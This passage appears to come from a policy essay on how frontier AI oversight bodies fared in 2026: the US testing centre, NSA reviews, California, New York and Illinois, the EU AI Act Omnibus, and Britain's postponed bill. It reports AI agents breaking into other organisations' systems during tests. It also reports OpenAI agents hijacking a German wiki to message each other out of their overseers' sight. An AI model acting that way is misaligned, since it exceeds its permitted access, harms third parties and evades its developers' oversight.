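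The May agreements came within weeks of Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos, as Stix would predict. The government was alarmed, and it had an office that had already signed two similar agreements. Without the institute, officials would probably still have obtained access to new models, since the companies were willing, but they would first have had to find people to run the tests.

The centre has little money. Members of the U.S. House (2026) noted in a letter that Congress had allocated it $10 million of NIST's $1.85 billion, about half of one per cent. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million and considers this far too low. AI super PACs spent about $79 million on the midterms, more than five times the $15 million figure. Smith (2026) reported in *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* that the centre was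 still advertising for AI experts in March.

NIST planned to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year, according to its *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), even though the president's request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The administration probably would not have protected the centre from those cuts if it wanted the centre to shrink. Congress must still provide the money.

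The centre's reputation is harder to protect. In June 2026 the press reported that the White House had told it to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre continue its work and publish as much of it as possible. He called the centre's experts a trusted resource for American developers and praised its published tests of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. Few two-year-old offices have a senator from the president's party defending them, and Budd's letter is some of the best evidence that the centre has allies.

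But Budd's reasons also show that the centre's allies want it to help American companies and warn about Chinese ones. Its later publications fit that aim. NIST has posted the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June. In October Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to developers, published a benchmark of chemistry risks through a partnership with the centre (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). Neither publication criticises an American developer, whereas the FDA built its reputation by obstructing a company that wanted to sell a drug in the United States.

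The centre also has to keep explaining its changes of name. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence*. The centre then took its third name in under three years.

### What the White House asked of developers in 2026

The president's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the most sensitive work to other agencies. Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency were to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they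 share it with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order rules out any licence or compulsory approval, and it gives NIST only a consulting role.

So the government did use an existing institution, but it chose the NSA over the centre. The NSA is far larger and has decades of hacking experience. The centre had been testing models for more than a year and a half, but it now leads only the unclassified evaluations.

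The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, as well as issuing the voluntary order. A company that has seen this may not feel free to refuse a voluntary request. The service also found that the order relied on existing funds, and that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money in 2027 to run the new clearinghouse for software flaws.

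The administration finished the details of its voluntary AI safety tests in early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. An official told Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, that the tests would measure hacking ability, but did not immediately explain how the government would score models or report the results. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at a White House meeting on 4 August. The government had no plans to publish the framework and would share it only with selected companies, according to Forlini (2026) in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Smaller developers complained about the secrecy, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

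Publishing the hacking tasks used in the tests would help developers train for them and could help attackers, so keeping the tests secret is easy to justify. Secrecy about the procedure is much harder to justify, and the June order classifies only the benchmarking. A coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Trump on 9 September to release the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished around then.

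The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the NSA can catch its mistakes, because the agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the work, because they don't depend on money from developers. It also recommends that NIST, the testing centre's parent agency, publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Companies would care about NIST's role because trusted partners get early access to the strongest models.

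On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*). Microsoft, which had agreed to federal testing in May, did not sign. The signers promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the audits would be internal and external and that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. Days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

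No statute backs these arrangements, so the next president could end them all in a day. The accord could still have a lasting effect if it leads companies to hire outside auditors, who would then have a business to defend. The 30-day reviews will have much less, because few people will know whether they worked. If the NSA quietly persuades a company to fix a dangerous model, its reputation will improve among a handful of executives and officials but not among the legislators who could put the reviews into law.

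### The state offices

The 2024 veto of SB 1047 fairly clearly affected California's choice of enforcer. SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's proposed Board of Frontier Models and gave the work to existing offices. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that developers publish their own safety frameworks and send incident reports and summaries of their risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for dealing with earthquakes and wildfires. No official approves a framework before publication. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Brookings estimates that the duties on large developers apply to only five to eight companies, so California may not need many staff, but they must be able to tell a serious safety plan from a vague one.

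There is little public evidence of how well this works. SB 53 requires the emergency office to publish an anonymised summary of incidents each year, but only from January 2027. As of early December 2026, neither the office nor the attorney general appears to have announced an incident or a fine.

Even the first summary may reveal little. In July, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that models had broken into real companies, yet SB 53 probably didn't require a report. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that come true, though it also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer. An empty record would therefore not prove that developers had been careful or that the office had been idle.

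New York's new office has a stronger design. It belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks and insurers, and it can write rules and charge the largest developers for its costs. Those fees protect it from the annual budget fights that threaten a federal programme. The department has influenced other governments before. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners drew on its 2017 cybersecurity rules for financial companies to write a model law that other states could adopt. But New York's frontier AI law doesn't take effect until January 2027, so the office has no enforcement record.

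Illinois's law starts in the same month as New York's and has the same maximum fines ($1 million, then $3 million). From 2028 Illinois will also rely on private auditors. If the state develops an influential body of experts, its members will probably be these auditors, not civil servants.

Compared with what an agency needs, each body is missing something important:

| Body | Statute | Money | Expert staff | Outside allies | Reputation |
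|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal testing centre | None of its own | $10m to $15m a year | Yes, but few | Both parties and large developers | Good with developers, little known to the public |
| NSA-led model reviews | Executive order only | Existing funds | Strong in hacking | Mostly inside government | Hard to earn in secret |
| California's emergency office | Yes | State budget | Mostly for disasters | Groups that backed SB 53 | None yet on AI |
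| New York's AI office | Yes | Fees from developers | Untested on AI | Groups that backed RAISE | Borrowed from its parent department |
| Illinois's auditors | Yes | Developers pay | Not needed until 2028 | Auditing firms, eventually | None yet |

The states have legal foundations but lack the experience of the federal centre, which has no such foundations. This arrangement is fragile because the FRONTIER Act's ceiling would displace most of the duties that the three state systems supervise. If the new Congress passed a similar law in early 2027, New York's office could lose most of its work within months of starting.

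### Two plans for a permanent federal body

Congress has considered establishing the testing centre in law since 2024, when Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young proposed a bill to do so for the institute, but that bill did not become law. At a hearing in January 2026, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Jay Obernolte that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Obernolte has sponsored legislation to make the centre permanent and thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

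Obernolte and Trahan's draft of June 2026 would write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*) and authorise three years of funding for the centre. An authorisation permits Congress to spend money, but the appropriations committees must still provide it each year, and they can provide less or none. Many of the programmes in Berry and colleagues' study were cut or eliminated even though they had been formally established. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a vendor of compliance services, is therefore too optimistic in taking the draft as a sign that the centre would continue whoever controlled Congress.

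The FRONTIER Act of July would create an Office of AI Security and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model. A developer would then have to take federal evaluators seriously whether or not it had agreed to a test. The suspension power resembles the FDA's more than anything the testing centre has, although the FDA's applicants must prove their case before they sell, while the secretary would have to act against a particular model. Callander's argument for creating an agency early also supports the act.

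A new office would start with no staff and no record, and would have to compete with AI companies for people who can evaluate frontier models. Congress could avoid much of the delay by moving the centre's evaluators into the new office. Then the institute of 2023 would have shaped a law it was never designed to enforce, the kind of effect Moynihan and Soss describe. If Congress instead built the office around the NSA's staff, the institute's influence would look small.

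Keeping the two bodies separate has the advantage of avoiding a conflict of interest. The centre is supposed to promote American AI abroad, so it would be badly placed to recommend suspending an American model. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. It did both jobs for about twenty years before Congress split it in two in 1974.

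## The European Union's early law and Britain's postponed one

The European Union has a statute and the power to fine companies, both of which the American testing centre lacks. Britain has neither, but its testing institute is better funded than the American one. Faced with the same new models in 2023, the EU wrote rules for them, while Britain set up a body to test them and left the law for later.

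### How general-purpose models entered the act

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it meant to regulate uses of AI. Software that ranked job applicants might count as "high-risk" and have to meet detailed requirements, but no rules applied to the underlying model itself. After the launch of ChatGPT, legislators decided to cover the models too, as Bertuzzi recounts in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

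The European Parliament wanted binding duties for model developers, but in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead. Two start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against the duties. In Callander's race, an industry gains political power as it grows, but Mistral had influence at seven months old because French ministers hoped it would become a national champion.

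Negotiators settled in December 2023 on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a level that probably only GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini had reached by then. A developer can contest the label, and the Commission can apply it to a model below the threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, which California's officials cannot do under SB 53.

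The developer of a general-purpose model must document it, tell businesses that build on it what it can do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

The act left the details to a code of practice. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the act, and those that don't sign must find another way. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed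 only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The result is closer to what France, Germany and Italy had asked for than one might expect of a law, except that the Commission can fine companies that breach the duties the code covers.

### The campaign for delay

In July 2025, a month before the model duties began to apply, more than 40 European chief executives wrote to the Commission asking for a two-year pause on both those duties and the high-risk rules. Mistral's chief executive signed the letter, and Mistral signed the code the same month.

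A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause. In September Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the act, still opposed a delay, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. On 19 November the Commission proposed one in a bill called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

The bill moved quickly because the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. It entered into force on 27 July. The dates below come mainly from White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

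| Part of the act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse images | None | 2 December 2026 |
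| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine model developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a high-risk safety component, removed machinery from the act's direct scope, weakened a duty to train staff in AI and simplified paperwork for small and medium-sized companies. It changed very little for models. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that it neither suspended nor deferred the existing model duties.

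### Did the act make friends or enemies?

The act's breadth did create opposition. Makers of lifts, toys and medical devices had little interest in frontier AI, but the high-risk rules could apply to all of them. The trade group ACT, which had complained that those rules were disproportionate for small companies, writes in *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus* (2026) that the Omnibus addresses several of its concerns. The duties on systemic-risk models, which affect only a handful of developers, survived intact. This is roughly what one would expect from Vogel's history of business lobbying.

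But the high-risk rules were also less ready. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council blame late technical standards and slow national governments for a compliance burden that was "heavier than expected". By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would act as their contact point, though this was due the previous August, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. The act gave standards bodies work, which could have made them its defenders, but their delays became the best argument for postponing it. This is self-undermining feedback, though it came more from poor preparation than from the law's effects on companies.

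The political mood had also changed. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the Omnibus to a call by European leaders in November 2024 for a "simplification revolution". Since February 2025 the Commission had proposed ten such packages, on subjects including farming, chemicals and defence. A narrower AI Act might well have ended up in one of them too.

Few members of Parliament defended the act. Parliament had passed it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, but in June 2026 a more right-wing Parliament passed the Omnibus by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Pisonero Hernández's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Greens and the Left group said the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the act. Four groups, from the liberals of Renew Europe to the far right, thought the cuts didn't go far enough.

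Companies that comply with the model rules have done little to defend them. OpenAI's head of policy for the region told Bertuzzi that the company had worked closely with the Commission on the code, a cordial statement that falls short of campaigning for the rules. Mistral signed the code while asking for its legal basis to be postponed. Both cases fit Pierson's point that the cost of complying gives a company little reason to resist repeal.

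The Omnibus extended the authority of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model rules, to many AI products that a model developer builds on its own models, and to AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. The office may have argued for this internally, but outsiders can't tell whose idea it was because the office belongs to the Commission, which wrote the proposal. Belonging to the Commission also prevents the office from resisting it in public, the way the independent French data protection authority did in 1989.

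The act's advisory bodies have more freedom. In June 2026 the Commission appointed an Advisory Forum and a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). In August Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, urged the Commission to address fundamental rights as well as cyberattacks and loss of control. In November the forum elected her as one of its two chairs, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules. So the act has given at least one of its defenders an official position, though the forum can only advise.

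### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year of its model rules, until 2 August 2026, the EU depended on companies' goodwill much as Britain did, because the Commission could not force a company to let it examine a model. In spring 2026 the Commission wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, while OpenAI volunteered access to a new model (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). By June Anthropic had offered Mythos to the cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

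The European Commission can now demand documents, inspect models, order a developer to reduce risks and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or up to €15 million if that turnover is below €500 million. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the Commission, nevertheless describes private "technical compliance dialogues" as the Commission's first choice.

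The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations during tests that summer. Both companies had already voluntarily supplied documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews. In November the Commission asked both companies for more.

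Staffing constrains the AI Office, which had 145 people in July, 38 of them working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed adding another 38, but they depend on the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants early use of the new powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". Her claim about path dependence will soon be testable. If the Commission has fined nobody by early 2027 but later starts issuing fines, Touzet will have been too pessimistic.

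Donald Trump's reaction may matter as much as the AI Office's size. After the Commission announced in July that it would fine Google €890 million under a separate competition law, he accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Most of the developers the AI Office supervises are American.

### Gaps in incident reporting

The act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The code sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

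The deadlines for reporting an incident depend on the harm it caused. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in about 18,000 posts. They stole nothing and did no measurable damage, so it is unclear which deadline applied, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out. OpenAI confirmed the incident publicly on 5 September and has filed a report, but the Commission won't say when it received the report.

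Companies also have to notice the incident first. Outside researchers discovered the wiki. Neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office had caught it.

The act's most serious gap concerns models still in testing. Lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that the act's research exemption means it does not cover the summer break-ins. One of these was at the AI platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released. *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, by the Digital SME Alliance, an association of small European technology companies, argues in response that another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale in Europe and subject to the act's full duties. The Commission can also argue that developers must notify it of a systemic-risk model while they are still developing it, which would make little sense if the act applied only from release.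 No court has ruled on the question.

The gap probably exists because the act was adapted from product law, and products normally do harm after they are sold. A revision could close the gap, but after the Omnibus, the act's supporters may fear that a second revision would remove more of it.

### Britain's missing bill

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It won a majority of more than 150 seats. Ministers planned a short bill that would have required developers to submit models to the government's testing institute. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said legislation would follow in 2025.

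In June 2025 Kyle put the AI bill off for at least another year so that it could cover copyright as well as safety, according to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*. The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, set out the government's planned laws for the coming session and contained no AI bill, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026). DLA Piper's *UK* (2026) found AI measures spread across other bills instead, including powers that would let companies test new products under controlled conditions. Sessions usually last about a year, so a frontier AI bill before the spring of 2027 would have to be a late addition.

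With that majority, the government could have passed the narrow bill, but it chose not to, for reasons that are hard to separate. It wanted investment from AI companies and good relations with the new Trump administration, and it was losing an argument with musicians and authors over the use of their work to train models. Combining safety with copyright made the bill broad. Breadth had also caused the AI Act trouble, but the Act was already law. Demand for regulation has continued during the delay, and in December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians were backing a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

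### An institute without a statute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 from a taskforce it had started earlier that year with £100 million. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, with the companies' permission. In February 2025 Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not deal with bias or free speech.

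The British institute has about £66 million a year, several times the American centre's budget, and more than 100 technical staff, far more than the AI Office's safety team has. A government can therefore build capacity without a statute. The institute has also survived a change of government, but Labour had never wanted to close it.

The institute has not brought about a law. It shaped the bill that ministers drafted, since compulsory testing requires a body able to do the tests. It may also have made the bill seem less urgent, because ministers could point to a respected body that already had access to new models. Nobody has shown which effect was stronger. The institute's staff are civil servants in the technology department, so they can't campaign for powers that their ministers have decided to postpone.

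### What the comparison can't separate

The EU and Britain differ in too many other ways to attribute their results to their first decisions. Britain is home to Google DeepMind, while the EU has no developer of that size. EU institutions have small budgets and govern mainly by writing rules, often on product safety, whereas British governments have preferred to rely on existing regulators. Britain, alone outside the EU, also has less to bargain with when the US government objects. Any of these differences could have led the EU to pass an early law and Britain to set up a testing institute.

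The two cases are also not independent. Britons already get some of the benefit of the AI Act, so their government, like a fourth American state, has less reason to pass its own law.

The two halves of the AI Act make a better comparison, because the same legislators passed them on the same day under the same legal tradition. Most model developers are American, so American pressure would have fallen mainly on the rules for models, yet the Omnibus relaxed the rules that mattered more to European manufacturers. American pressure therefore explains the Omnibus poorly, whatever part it played in Britain. The model rules also applied to fewer companies, had a finished code of practice and were already in force when the Commission proposed the delay. Any one of these differences might have been enough to spare them the delay.
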